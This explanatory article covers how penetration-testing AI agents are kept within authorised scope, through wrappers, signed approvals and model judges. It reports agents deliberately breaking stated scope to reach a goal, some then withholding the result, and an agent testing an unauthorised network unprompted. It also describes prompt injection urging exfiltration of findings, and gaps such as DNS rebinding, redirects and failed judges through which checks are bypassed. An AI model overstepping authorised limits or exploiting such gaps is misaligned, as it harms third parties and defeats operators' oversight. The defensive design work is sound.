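# Scope-Checked Attack Tools and General Shell Access for AI Hacking Agents

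## What does it mean to check the scope of an offensive tool?

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, carried out with the owner's permission. The testers look for weaknesses, exploit them as an intruder would, and report them so that the owner can fix them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete test as running from reconnaissance through scanning and exploitation to gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and writing the report. Until recently people did all of this work, but agents built on large language models now do a growing part of it. Of the 81 papers the survey covers, two are from 2023 and 66 are from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

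The owner's permission has limits, no matter who does the testing. Checking the scope of an offensive tool means confirming, before the tool runs, that its target machine is within those limits.

### Permission and its limits

The authorised scope of a test is the set of machines, networks and applications that the testers may attack, less any exclusions. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises the client to write down which network addresses may be tested and which systems are excluded. Its example of an exclusion is a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing. If part of the client's system is on another company's network, that company usually must also consent in writing.

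The scope is part of the rules of engagement, the written terms of the test, which also cover permitted techniques, working hours and people to call when something breaks. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines these terms as giving the testers "authority to conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions", and the same activities are a break-in without that authority.

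Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as published by CustomsMobile, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and so obtains certain kinds of information. Both offences depend on the person's state of mind, and neither passage settles how a court should treat an operator whose software picked the wrong machine by itself. In 2022, the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, in a policy announced in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, but the policy did not change the statute.

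Even human testers with a contract have gone to jail in a dispute over who could give permission. In 2019, police caught Justin Wynn and Gary DeMercurio, who worked for the security firm Coalfire, breaking into a county courthouse in Iowa as part of a test for the state's court system. Local officers said the state court administration had no authority to let them in, and the two men spent more than 12 hours in jail (Security Today, 2020). The court system then said they had gone beyond the contract. They sued, and the defendants will pay them $600,000 under a January 2026 agreement (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). Their test was a physical break-in, but the same dispute can arise over any machine the client doesn't own.

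Attacking a machine outside the scope can also cause practical harm. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a penetration test can damage systems or put them out of action, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Unlike the client, the owner of a machine outside the scope has not accepted the risk in advance and has no one standing by. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScopeBench* that agents mostly work on live systems that nobody can easily rebuild, so a stray action harms a third party rather than the agent's developer.

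### An example network

Suppose a client authorises an attack on the network 10.20.0.0/24, except for the host 10.20.0.10, which runs the payroll. The neighbouring network, 10.20.1.0/24, belongs to somebody else, who has not authorised an attack. The two networks are connected, so traffic from one can reach the other.

An address of this type has 32 binary digits, written as four numbers from 0 to 255 that each stand for eight digits. The number after the slash is how many leading digits all addresses in a block share. In 10.20.0.0/24, the first 24 digits (the "10.20.0" part) are fixed and the last eight vary, which gives 2⁸ = 256 addresses, from 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.0.255. Excluding the payroll host leaves 255.

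A smaller number after the slash means a larger block. The block 10.20.0.0/23 has nine free binary digits and therefore 512 addresses, which are the client's 256 and the neighbour's 256. A tester who types 23 instead of 24 also sends traffic to the neighbour's entire network.

### The tools

A scanner sends traffic to a set of addresses and interprets the responses. Port scanners identify which machines are running and which services each offers, such as a web server or a file server. Vulnerability scanners also compare those services with a database of known weaknesses. Most scanners accept a whole block of addresses as their target, so a single command can reach hundreds of machines. Scanning is one of the less disruptive parts of the work, but Scarfone and colleagues note that it can slow a network down and that many vulnerability scanners include tests that try to disable a service.

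An exploit is a program that uses a specific weakness to make a machine do something its owner never intended. An exploit framework, of which Metasploit is the best known, gathers many exploits behind one interface. The operator picks an exploit, enters the target's address and chooses a payload, the code that will run on the target if the exploit works. The framework delivers both and manages the connection to the compromised machine. According to Scarfone and colleagues, an assessment is riskiest at this stage, when testers prove a weakness by using it.

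A remote-execution tool, such as SSH on Linux or PsExec on Windows, uses a valid password or key to run commands on another computer over the network. Administrators use these tools every day. Testers use them with credentials found earlier in the test, often for pivoting, which means using a compromised machine to reach others. Because the credentials are valid, the tester doesn't need a software flaw. If an administrator has used one password on both networks in the example, a login found on 10.20.0.15 will also work on a machine in 10.20.1.0/24.

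### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model that chooses actions in a loop and sees their results. The model only produces text, and ordinary software called a harness carries out its requests. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model proposes an action, the software executes it and returns the observation to the model, and this repeats until the run ends.

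A run in the example network might begin with the harness giving the model a task and a list of tools. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a port scan with the target 10.20.0.15. The harness runs the scan and appends the results to the model's input. If the results show that the machine runs an old web server, the model might then call a tool to test that server. The loop stops when the model marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit. Caldwell and colleagues allowed 100 tool calls and one hour.

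He et al. recount that PentestGPT, an early system, could reason about an attack, but a human operator had to type the commands and report the results back. The operator therefore read every target address before any traffic left the machine. An agent runs commands itself, so nobody checks the addresses unless the software does.

### Two ways to equip an agent

One design gives the agent a fixed tool set, which is its only way to act. Each tool sits behind a wrapper, code that receives the tool call and can refuse, change or log it before the tool runs. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe the order of steps for such a wrapper, based on a testing platform they built. The wrapper records the request, then checks the target against the authorised scope before it checks time budgets, cleans up the arguments and runs the tool. If the target is out of scope, the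 model receives a refusal. In the example, a scan of 10.20.0.15 would run, while a scan of 10.20.0.10 or 10.20.1.7 would send no traffic.

The other design gives the agent general shell access, meaning a command line on the attack machine, the computer from which it works. This machine often runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools. Through the shell, the agent can run any installed program, combine programs, and write and run new ones. A tool list may also include a general-execution tool, which runs whatever command or code the model supplies. Such a tool amounts to a shell, no matter what else is on the list.

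The shell is more common in practice. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Of the 159 who used language models for the work, 54.1% relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code, which work through a command line, and 21.4% on agents made for penetration testing. A shell is attractive because testers keep needing to do things that no tool list covers. But an agent with a shell can also send traffic to any address its machine can reach, including the payroll host and the neighbour in the example.

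### Why an agent leaves its scope

The simplest reason an agent goes out of scope is that it mistakes the target while trying to follow its instructions. In an example from David and colleagues, the client has authorised the subdomains of example.com. The agent requests a page there, and the server redirects it to admin.example-corp.com, which has a similar name but is not authorised. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes this as a common failure and notes that name lookups can also cause it, because an innocent-looking machine name can resolve to an address on someone else's network.

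An agent may also know the scope and still go outside it to pursue its goal. Caldwell and colleagues built 30 tasks in which the agent could find a secret only by breaking the stated scope, so every success proved a violation. In some runs the agent broke the scope and obtained the secret, then withheld it and looked for a permitted way to get the same result. Yu and colleagues saw something similar when human testers directed the agent. One tester asked it to test the connection to two authorised networks, and it found a third that was out of scope and tested that too, unprompted. Such violations can happen without an attacker, though how often they happen is a separate question.

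The remaining reason is that a testing agent has to read what its targets send, and whoever controls a target can plant hostile instructions in a web page, a document or a comment in source code. Security researchers call this prompt injection. David and colleagues describe a hidden comment on a web page that tells the assistant to send everything it has found to an outside address.

A scope check is meant to stop all three when they result in traffic to a forbidden machine. It compares the target with the scope, whatever the reason for the call. In David and colleagues' example, the same rule blocks the redirect and the attempt to send the findings away.

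A check on targets cannot catch a forbidden act against a permitted machine. In one task that Caldwell and colleagues built, the agent may try to read a restricted ticket on a helpdesk website but may not reassign the ticket to itself. Both requests go to the same server, so a check on targets would allow both. Likewise, if planted text persuades an agent to delete files on 10.20.0.15, the command passes any check of the address. The contracts that David and colleagues propose therefore also limit the type of action, the number of requests and where findings may be sent. A check on targets also depends on the operator entering the scope correctly, because it will enforce a mistyped scope as written.

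### Telling and enforcing

The operator can write the scope into the prompt (the text that instructs the model), or a programmer can build it into software between the model and the network.

*ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing agents, gives a good example of a written scope limit. Its instructions restrict the agent to "the declared origin and paths under it" and tell it to treat everything the target sends as untrusted evidence. Noumi and colleagues call an instruction like this a request rather than a control, and they give three ways it can fail. A model's output varies by chance, so the same prompt will sometimes produce a different action. The instruction can drop out of the model's context during a long run. Planted text may also override it. A practitioner in the survey by Yu and colleagues had encountered the second problem at work, where the boundaries can get lost as a session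 grows and the software compresses its history.

More careful wording does not seem to fix this. Caldwell and colleagues stated each scope once as a casual message and once as a formal brief with headed sections, and found no consistent difference in violations across their eight models. Thirty tasks are too few to prove that wording never matters, but the results indicate that a formal document is a poor substitute for a technical barrier.

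Noumi and colleagues borrow the mathematical argument for enforcement from operating-system security. Let *D* be the authorised scope and target(*a*) the target machine of an action *a*. The software computes a function *g*(*a*), equal to 1 if target(*a*) belongs to *D* and 0 otherwise, and executes *a* only if *g*(*a*) = 1. The probability that an executed action falls outside *D* is then zero, whatever model made the request, even one that an attacker has taken over completely. With a prompt alone, that probability is at least as high as the chance that the model requests such an action. Even if each call had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of straying, independently of the others, a run of 500 calls would leave the scope at least once with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

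It is still worth telling the model its scope, and Noumi and colleagues recommend doing so alongside the check. An agent that knows its scope makes fewer calls that the check will refuse, and stating that the test is authorised makes the model's provider less likely to mistake lawful work for a crime.

The zero in the argument holds only if every access, by any route, passes the check, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. David and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and prove their guarantee only for actions that pass through the monitor. An agent that acts only through wrapped tool calls can meet the condition if each wrapper identifies the real target. With a shell, the agent can open a connection to 10.20.1.7 without calling a wrapped tool.

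## How does a wrapper decide whether a target is in scope?

Most published wrappers check a tool call in roughly the same order. The wrapper extracts every target from the call's arguments, converts the addresses to one standard form and looks up any names. It then applies the exclusions, matches the targets against the authorised list and refuses whatever the list does not cover. A call that passes should run against the same addresses the wrapper checked, and the wrapper should log refusals as well as approvals.

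The security firm IntegSec follows most of this order in a program that sits between an agent and its attack tools. The operator writes the scope in a file, and the program checks each call against it in eight steps, which also cover banned techniques and the dates of the test. IntegSec has published the design but no figures on how often the program catches out-of-scope calls. The same is true of most wrappers described here.

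### From arguments to addresses

In the simplest call, one argument holds the target. But tools name that argument differently, and some accept several targets at once. IntegSec therefore wrote extraction rules for 19 tools and a general search for target-like arguments for the rest. The wrapper has to read more for some kinds of tools, such as exploits, whose settings can contain more than one address.

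The same address can also be written in several ways. Some programs accept 10.20.0.10 as a single decimal number, in hexadecimal, or inside a longer address in IPv6, the newer addressing system. A check that compares text can miss these variants. If the wrapper first converts every address to a single number, 10.20.0.10 becomes 169,082,890 however the agent wrote it. The wrapper can then check whether that number falls within the block 10.20.0.0/24, which runs from 169,082,880 to 169,083,135.

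*Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a paper on rebuilding apps with AI agents, reports a mistake of this kind in a real filter meant to block requests to internal machines. The filter let IPv4 addresses through when they were written in IPv6 form. A list of forbidden addresses is especially vulnerable to this mistake because it lets through any address it fails to recognise. A list of permitted addresses is safer because it blocks unrecognised addresses.

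A machine can also have both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address. If the scope lists only IPv4 addresses, the wrapper will refuse the IPv6 address even of an authorised machine, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. If the client also authorises a block of IPv6 addresses, the operator has to exclude the payroll host under both of its addresses.

### The rule and the example

Let *A* be the set of authorised addresses, *E* the excluded ones and *T* the targets of the call. The wrapper allows the call only if

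*T* ⊆ *A* ∖ *E*,

which means that every target is on the authorised list and none is excluded. In the example network, *A* is 10.20.0.0/24 and *E* contains only the payroll host.

Suppose the agent asks to scan 10.20.0.0/23, which covers 512 addresses. Of these, 255 are permitted. The other 257 are the neighbour's 256 addresses and the payroll host. The wrapper refuses the call because the range includes at least one forbidden address.

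The wrapper also has to reject a scan of 10.20.0.0/24, even though the client authorised exactly that block, because it contains the excluded payroll host. Checking only the block's first and last addresses would miss this, so the wrapper needs a separate test for whether the block overlaps any exclusion. Exclusions also have to take precedence over authorisations. In IntegSec's example, the operator authorises the subdomains of acme.com but excludes hr.acme.com, and the program blocks that host even though it also matches the authorised list.

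If the wrapper finds no target, *T* is the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so the call passes. IntegSec allows this on purpose, since a tool that only reports its version number has no target. But a call also passes if it has a target that the extraction rules fail to find. It would be safer to require at least one target from every tool that can send traffic, and to exempt the harmless tools by name.

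Designs also differ in what they do when the operator has set no scope. HydraSight, an open-source console for directing attack tools with a language model, runs nothing against a target until the operator enters an address range and types a confirmation. According to the documentation page *Target scope*, the Yorishiro proxy, which forwards an agent's web requests, permits every target if there are no rules, so an operator who forgets to load them has no protection.

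### Refusing a call or trimming it

Instead of refusing the /23 scan, a wrapper could remove the 257 forbidden addresses and scan the other 255. It can easily split the permitted addresses into eight smaller blocks, of 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 addresses, which most scanners accept as a list.

Trimming saves the agent a second attempt, but if the wrapper doesn't report the trim, the results will show no machines in 10.20.1.0/24 and the agent may conclude that the network is empty. The operator also loses a warning, since an agent that asks for the /23 has misread or ignored its scope. Refusing the call and giving the reason avoids both problems. Trimming makes more sense when an authorised block contains a few excluded addresses, such as the payroll host's. The wrapper should then return a list of the addresses it removed.

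*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) reports a serious gap in NeuroSploit, a harness that trims out-of-scope hosts from its target list. NeuroSploit reads its scope from a digitally signed permission. In testing, it rejected a permission that someone had altered or signed with the wrong key, flagged an expired one, and correctly dropped an unauthorised host from the list. But when the main target of the run was outside the permission, NeuroSploit scanned it anyway and logged the action as allowed, because it never compared the main target with the trimmed list.

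This is one of the few published tests of a scope check. Dos Santos, who wrote the software, found the gap by running simple cases, and has only partly carried out a test plan that includes harder ones, such as redirects, alternative spellings and hostnames that change address.

### Names, redirects and shared addresses

Agents often give a target by name, and the wrapper has to look up its address in the domain name system (DNS). A name can have several addresses, all of which belong in *T*. But the tool may look the name up again when it runs, and whoever controls the name can change the answer between the two lookups.

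Security researchers call this DNS rebinding. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a case in a widely used software library that connects agents to tools. An attacker's domain first points to an acceptable outside address, so the connection passes its check. Shortly afterwards, the attacker points the domain at an internal address, and when the software uses the name again, it connects to a machine on the local network. The library shipped without protection against this until version 1.24.0. In a penetration test, the same trick could make an authorised agent attack somebody else's machine.

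The usual remedy is to pin the address, so that the tool must connect to the one the wrapper checked. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agent tools, recommends pinning. *Sandlock* (2026), a system for confining agents' code, looks up each permitted name once at the start and keeps the result. But if the client's service moves during a long test, the pinned address may pass to another customer of the same hosting company. The contracts of David and colleagues therefore repeat the lookup at a declared interval, and any change requires recompiling the scope. IntegSec's eight steps include a lookup and block the call if it fails, but they do not include pinning.

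Redirects cause a similar problem, because the tool goes on to contact an address that the wrapper has not checked. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed standard for connecting agents, requires checks before the lookup, after it, before the connection and after every redirect. A wrapper can check redirects by following each one itself, or by switching off automatic redirects so that the agent has to request the new page in a fresh call. The Yorishiro proxy also rechecks a web address after the agent edits it or inserts test data, since either can change the destination.

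Even a correct, pinned address may not identify the client, because hosting companies often put many customers behind one address and the server picks the customer from the name in the request. *Domain Decoupling Attack* (2026) describes a case where one check approves a permitted name and another approves the address it resolves to, but the connection requests a different customer at that address. Both checks are correct, but neither compares the requested name with the approved one. For web traffic, the wrapper needs to check the requested name and the address together.

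That doesn't help with a port scan, which tests the shared machine whatever name the agent used. The hosting company owns that machine, so the client's permission may not cover it. David and colleagues raise the same question about a client's subdomain that is an alias for another company's delivery network. They settle it in advance with a fixed policy on aliases, and they reject private addresses unless the operator has listed them.

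Wildcards, which authorise many names at once, mean different things in different programs. In IntegSec's program, \*.acme.com covers app.acme.com but not deep.sub.acme.com, which is one level deeper. In the Yorishiro proxy, \*.example.com covers subdomains but not example.com itself. *Sandlock* doesn't accept wildcards, because it needs an address to check for every permitted name. An operator who copies a scope from one program to another may therefore authorise a different set of machines without noticing.

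### Who can change the scope

These checks work only if neither the agent nor the target can edit the scope list. An agent that can write to the scope file can authorise its own next target, and planted text can lead it to do so. Even without the agent's help, whoever runs the DNS records for example.com can create a name that matches the wildcard and point it at any address. This is a good reason to require that the address be on a list too.

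A scope can change legitimately during a test, for instance when the client remembers another server, but the agent may mistake ordinary conversation for such a change. In a case recorded by Yu and colleagues, the model suggested several next steps, one of them on an out-of-scope network, and the tester selected it. The model treated the selection as authorisation and carried on even after it had recognised that the network was missing from the original scope. A change of scope should therefore reach the wrapper through a separate channel, such as a new file from the operator, and never through the chat.

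The Yorishiro proxy lets the agent adjust the scope only within the operator's limits. It has two layers of rules. The operator sets the first at startup, and nobody can change it during the run. The agent can add rules to the second, but the proxy rejects the whole change if any permission in it falls outside the operator's. A refusal in either layer overrides a permission in the other. HydraSight likewise allows only targets that are in both the range the operator confirmed and the rules of engagement.

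How well a digital signature protects the list from tampering depends on who holds the signing key. NeuroSploit uses one secret key both to sign permissions and to check them, so anyone who can check a permission could also forge one. Dos Santos recommends instead that the client sign with a private key and the harness hold only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

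ROE Gate's *Your AI Pentest Agent Has No Rules. Until Now* describes a design that requires a signed approval for each action. The agent sends its tool call to a separate service, which checks it against the rules of engagement. If the call passes, the service issues a signed approval that is tied to the requested action and a fingerprint of the scope file, works once, and expires after 30 seconds. A second program runs the tool only after verifying all of this. The agent never holds the signing key, so it can't approve its own calls or reuse an old approval for a new target. Approvals issued under an old scope stop working when the operator changes the file. The page cites other researchers' figures on how often agents take risky actions, but gives no test results for ROE Gate.

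IntegSec's log records the tool, the target, the addresses found, the decision and the rule that produced it, with passwords removed. Refusals belong in the log because they show what the agent tried to do, and ROE Gate's sample configuration stops a run after three consecutive refusals. The log also needs protection from tampering. HydraSight adds to each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, so deleting or altering a line breaks the chain. As dos Santos points out, someone who can rewrite the entire log can also recompute the chain undetected unless the operator regularly stores a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

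### Fixed rules and model judges

The checks described so far follow fixed rules, so they give the same answer every time, and persuasion can't change it. But they need a scope written as a list, and clients often write theirs in prose and limit actions and data as well as machines. The alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the written scope and the proposed call and decides whether to allow the call.

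Dreadnode's *AgentJudge* describes a product of this kind, whose judge can allow a call, deny it or ask the operator. The judge normally sees the operator's messages and the agent's earlier calls, but not the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. If the judge fails to answer, the agent's turn ends by default. But if the judge cannot log in to its model provider, for example because a password has expired, it switches itself off and every later call in the session runs unchecked.

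The best evidence on judges comes from *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the same company. Five professional penetration testers labeled 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs in which the tasks tempted agents out of scope, and they marked about 7.7% of the calls as violations. Eight models then judged each call with different amounts of context. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its refusals that were correct.

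| Judge | What it saw besides the call and general rules | Recall | Precision | Calls refused | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | 2% | 55% | 0.2% | $6.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The operator's request | 94% | 39% | 18.8% | $4.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | The request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | 13.3% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2 | The whole run so far | 86% | 53% | 12.6% | $6.01 |

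The configuration in the second row has the highest recall, but it would still let through about 22 of the roughly 377 violations and refuse about 565 legitimate calls. The first row shows that a judge is nearly useless if it doesn't know the scope. The general rules in this test named no targets, so this result isn't evidence against address lists.

Caldwell and colleagues ran these tests in June 2026, so newer models may do better. They tested each call only once per configuration and did not test whether planted text could fool a judge. No judge could agree with all five testers on every call, because the testers themselves disagreed on 11.9% of the calls.

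Scope is easier to judge when the judge can read the finished run, but by then the traffic has already left the machine. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell and colleagues used a judge that could search the full record and work out where redirects and aliases had led. An audit found that it had missed none of 36 violations, though it sometimes flagged legitimate runs.

A judge's accuracy depends largely on how completely the operator has stated the scope. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the automatic approval systems of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The tasks were software maintenance, such as deleting old files, rather than penetration testing. The three systems approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in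 any tool output, so the judges had no way of knowing them. When the researchers added the missing rules, the systems approved 8% to 26% of those actions and refused fewer legitimate ones.

Replacing the judge with a stronger model did not reliably help. In Claude Code, the stronger model approved 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions, down from 10, but only because it gave no verdict on the difficult cases, which the software treats as a refusal. In another set of tasks, refusals of legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134 of 224. A judge that refuses whenever it has no answer is safe, but it may block so much that operators turn it off.

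Fixed rules and judges differ most on assets that the scope does not clearly cover. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* gives an example in which the client authorises all subdomains of example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent discovers internal-staging.example.com. A fixed rule allows it because it is a subdomain of example.com and is not the one excluded, but the client may well have meant to exclude every staging server. The same rule refuses any asset that matches nothing on the scope list, even if the client would have been happy to include it.

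The paper proposes using a small, specialised model to estimate the probability that the asset is in scope. In the example, the estimate might be 0.55, and the harness would pass the question to a person. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the assets scored at 0.8 are in scope. The paper quotes an average error of about 25 percentage points for one such model and 8 for another. Their makers measured these errors on unrelated tasks, and nobody has tested either model on scope decisions. Dreadnode's judge takes a simpler approach and denies the call when it is uncertain. It refers a call to the operator only if the operator has marked that type of action in advance.

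ROE Gate combines the two methods. Fixed rules run first and their refusals are final, so the judge handles only the cases they leave open. The judge receives the action and the rules of engagement but none of the agent's conversation, and ROE Gate concludes that the agent therefore cannot manipulate it. That claim is probably too strong, because the agent writes the action's arguments and could copy planted text into them. Running the fixed rules first is still sensible because it limits the damage from a fooled judge, which cannot approve an address that the rules have refused.

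## What has to be checked in scanners, exploit frameworks and remote-execution tools?

A wrapper has to find the target address in a call before it can compare that address with the scope, and attack tools specify their targets in different ways. A scanner takes a list of targets but may find more while it runs. An exploit framework accepts the number of a connection it has already opened in place of an address, so a call may contain no address. A remote-execution tool runs a command on one named host, and that command can reach other hosts.

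### Scanners

According to Nmap's *Target Specification*, the port scanner treats everything on its command line as a target unless it is an option or an option's value. A wrapper that receives the command as one string must therefore identify which options take a value, or it will confuse values with targets.

Nmap accepts names, addresses, blocks and ranges as targets, and one command can mix them. For example, 192.168.3-5,7.1 stands for four addresses on four networks. A block size can also follow a name. If the name of the client's web server resolves to 10.20.0.15 and the agent adds /23 to it, Nmap scans all 512 addresses in that block, including the neighbour's. A wrapper that looked up the name and checked only the resulting address would approve the scan.

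Nmap can also run with no target on the command line, either by reading targets from a file or by picking random addresses on the internet. If the operator sets the number of random addresses to zero, it keeps scanning indefinitely. A wrapper should refuse random targets. It should also write any target file itself, from addresses it has approved, because an agent that can edit the file could change it after the check.

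Nmap has long let operators list hosts to skip, even if they fall inside the range being scanned. Nmap's documentation suggests this for critical servers, machines that react badly to scans and "subnets administered by other people". A wrapper can add the payroll host to this list in every call, so the agent can scan 10.20.0.0/24 without first removing that host from the range. The list also gives some protection if the wrapper's own matching has a bug. Like any list of forbidden addresses, though, it doesn't protect hosts the operator forgot to include.

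That weakness matters most with scripts, small programs that extend a scan. Nmap's *Library target* explains that some scripts can add newly discovered hosts to a running scan. The operator must allow this with an extra argument, but by default there is then no limit on the number of hosts added. Doreau's *Script targets-traceroute* describes a script that adds the routers on the way to the target. Those routers may well belong to an internet provider.

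Nmap's *add targets proposal* anticipated part of this problem. It required the program to compare new hosts with the exclusion list and called for a default limit to prevent runaway scans. In the example network, the exclusion list would keep a script from adding the payroll host, but not a machine in 10.20.1.0/24 unless the operator had excluded that network too. The wrapper would not catch that addition, because it finished its check before the scan began. It should refuse the argument that permits new hosts and make the agent request each discovered host in a new call.

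Some scripts send traffic to other machines without adding them to the scan. Nmap's *Usage and Examples* describes one category that broadcasts on the local network to find hosts not listed as targets, and another that may send data to third parties. For example, a script that looks up who owns an address reveals the target's address to the registry it queries. A client who wants the test kept confidential may object to this, even though it is hardly an attack.

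Nmap can also load a script from any file, and it runs scripts without a sandbox to limit what they can do. An agent that can write files and choose any script can therefore use the scanner to run arbitrary code. A safer wrapper lets the agent choose only from a short list of scripts that the operator has read.

### Crawlers and web scanners

A crawler starts at one web page and follows links, many of which lead away from the client's site. The two common testing tools for websites, ZAP and PortSwigger's Burp Suite, let a human tester define a scope. ZAP's *Modes* recommends Protected mode, in which the tester can crawl, scan and resend requests only within the scope. Standard mode restricts nothing. Nothing is in scope by default, according to ZAP's *Scope*, so Protected mode blocks these actions until the tester sets a scope.

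Burp Suite has a stricter option that drops every out-of-scope request, even one that the browser explicitly makes, according to PortSwigger's *Scope settings*. The option is at least eight years old. A PortSwigger employee recommended it to Andrej (2018), who had asked in *automatic dropping of out of scope requests* how to stop a browser's background connections to unrelated domains.

Without such a block, a defined scope may not keep the tool from contacting other sites. Wes (2021), another Burp user, added one site to the scope, started a scan with the default settings and saw the scanner access linked domains such as Facebook and Google. ZAP's developers permit something similar because some of the tool's tests open the site in a real browser, which has to load JavaScript files from other domains, and blocking these files often breaks the site. ZAP attacks only the sites that the tester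 specifies, and its developers regard the other traffic as no different from ordinary browsing.

A wrapper could keep one list of sites the agent may attack and another of sites from which its browser may load files. The second list should be short, because the tested page determines which requests the browser sends, and an attacker may control that page. Blocking every site not on the first list is simpler to enforce, but the agent will then miss the parts of the tested site that depend on outside files.

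These features protect a careful tester from mistakes, but the tester can turn them off. ZAP lets other software change its mode through an API, which is how an agent would normally operate it. Burp's scope settings apply only to the current project, so they would no longer apply if an agent could open a new one. The wrapper therefore has to deny the agent access to the functions that change the mode, scope or project.

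The operator also has to keep the scope lists in several tools consistent. *Tracking hostnames and IP addresses in-scope for the project*, from the security firm SpecterOps, describes software that stores a test's scope in one place. The software can mark a list of hosts as "disallowed" or as needing caution, and export lists as text files for tools such as Nmap and Burp Suite. Generating every tool's list from one source leaves fewer chances for a typing error, but an error in that source will appear in every list.

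### Exploit frameworks

Metasploit divides its attacks into modules, each with its own options. In a sample exploit from Metasploit's guide to pivoting, the options include the target hosts, a chain of proxies to send the traffic through, and the address where the tester's machine will wait for a connection. A wrapper that checks only the target option misses the proxies and the listening address.

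Metasploit now has an official server that connects it to language models. *MCP server*, by Metasploit's maintainer Rapid7, announced a first version with eight tools, all read-only. The current version has 16, according to Metasploit's documentation. Four are off by default, and a single switch turns them all on. These four run a module, test whether a target is vulnerable, close a connection to a compromised machine, and send text over such a connection.

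The server checks the form of each call, such as the spelling of option names and the length of values, but its documentation describes no list of permitted targets. A neighbour's address would pass these checks as easily as the client's. An operator who needs a scope check has to put one in front of the server, and it should also cover the vulnerability test, which sends traffic to the target even though it exploits nothing.

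#### Callback addresses

Many payloads connect from the compromised machine back to the tester's attack machine at a callback address, which needs a different check from the target address. The attack machine is usually outside the authorised scope, so a wrapper that compared the callback address with the scope would refuse ordinary exploits. If the operator added the attack machine to the scope, the agent would have permission to attack it. If the wrapper ignored the callback address, a typing error or a planted instruction could give a stranger control of the client's machine.

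The operator should therefore keep a separate list of permitted callback addresses. During pivoting, this list may have to include machines the agent has already compromised. In one of Metasploit's examples, the final target can't reach the tester directly, so its payload connects to the first compromised machine, which relays the traffic.

A payload that the agent saves as a file is also hard to check, because the file contains a callback address but no target. It will run wherever somebody opens it, so if the agent leaves it on a drive that the client shares with the neighbour, it could run on the neighbour's machine. A wrapper can check the host behind every new connection and close the connection if the host is out of scope, but by then the payload has already run there.

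#### Sessions and routes

A session is an open connection to a compromised machine, and Metasploit identifies it by a number. An agent acts on that machine by sending the session number and up to 10,000 characters of text. A wrapper that checks only for addresses will find no target and may allow the call.

The wrapper therefore has to look up which host the session number refers to. It can use the session list from Metasploit's server, which gives each session's target host and the module that opened it. The wrapper should refuse any session it can't match to an authorised host.

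An operator can also add a route in Metasploit, which sends all traffic for a certain network through a session on a compromised host. The tester can then reach machines that only that host can contact. In the guide's sample run, the operator names one network, but the module also adds a second network of 4,096 addresses that it found on the compromised host. Rapid7 also describes a setting that sends any traffic not covered by another route through the session. A new route can put many unauthorised machines within reach of the next call, even though adding it doesn't attack anything.

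Later Metasploit calls still contain the destination address, so the wrapper can check it. However, thousands of organisations can use the same private address, such as 10.20.0.15, on their internal networks. When traffic goes through a session, 10.20.0.15 may be a different machine from the one the client authorised, so the wrapper has to check the address together with the traffic's route.

Other tools can also use a session, and how they connect to it affects whether a wrapper can read the real destination. With a port forward, Metasploit gives a remote service an address on the attack machine. A scanner or browser then connects to that address, and nothing in its call identifies the real destination. With a proxy, the call still includes the real destination and Metasploit relays the traffic, so a proxy is better for scope checks. The Metasploit project also discourages port forwards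 because each covers only one port on one host. If the operator does allow them, the wrapper needs to record where each one leads.

### Remote-execution tools

A call to a remote-execution tool contains a host, a login and a command. Tengu (2026) is an open-source server that gives language models about 80 security tools. Two of them run commands on Windows machines, and one runs a command in a Metasploit session. Tengu filters every call for dangerous characters, checks the host against a list of permitted hosts, applies a rate limit and logs the call.

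The list of permitted hosts works well for checking which machine the agent logs in to. If 10.20.1.7 is not on the list, the wrapper can refuse the login before any traffic leaves. The command is harder to check because it is free text that another machine will interpret. It may name a second host, start a script already stored on the remote machine, or assemble an address only when it runs. A filter could search the command for addresses, but it would miss any that don't appear in the text.

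Filtering out dangerous characters prevents an argument from starting an extra command on the attack machine, but it doesn't restrict the command that a remote-execution tool is meant to run on another machine. Tengu requires a person to confirm before it runs a Metasploit module or guesses passwords. Its documentation doesn't list the remote-execution tools or the session tool as needing confirmation, although they give the agent at least as much freedom.

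### After the break-in

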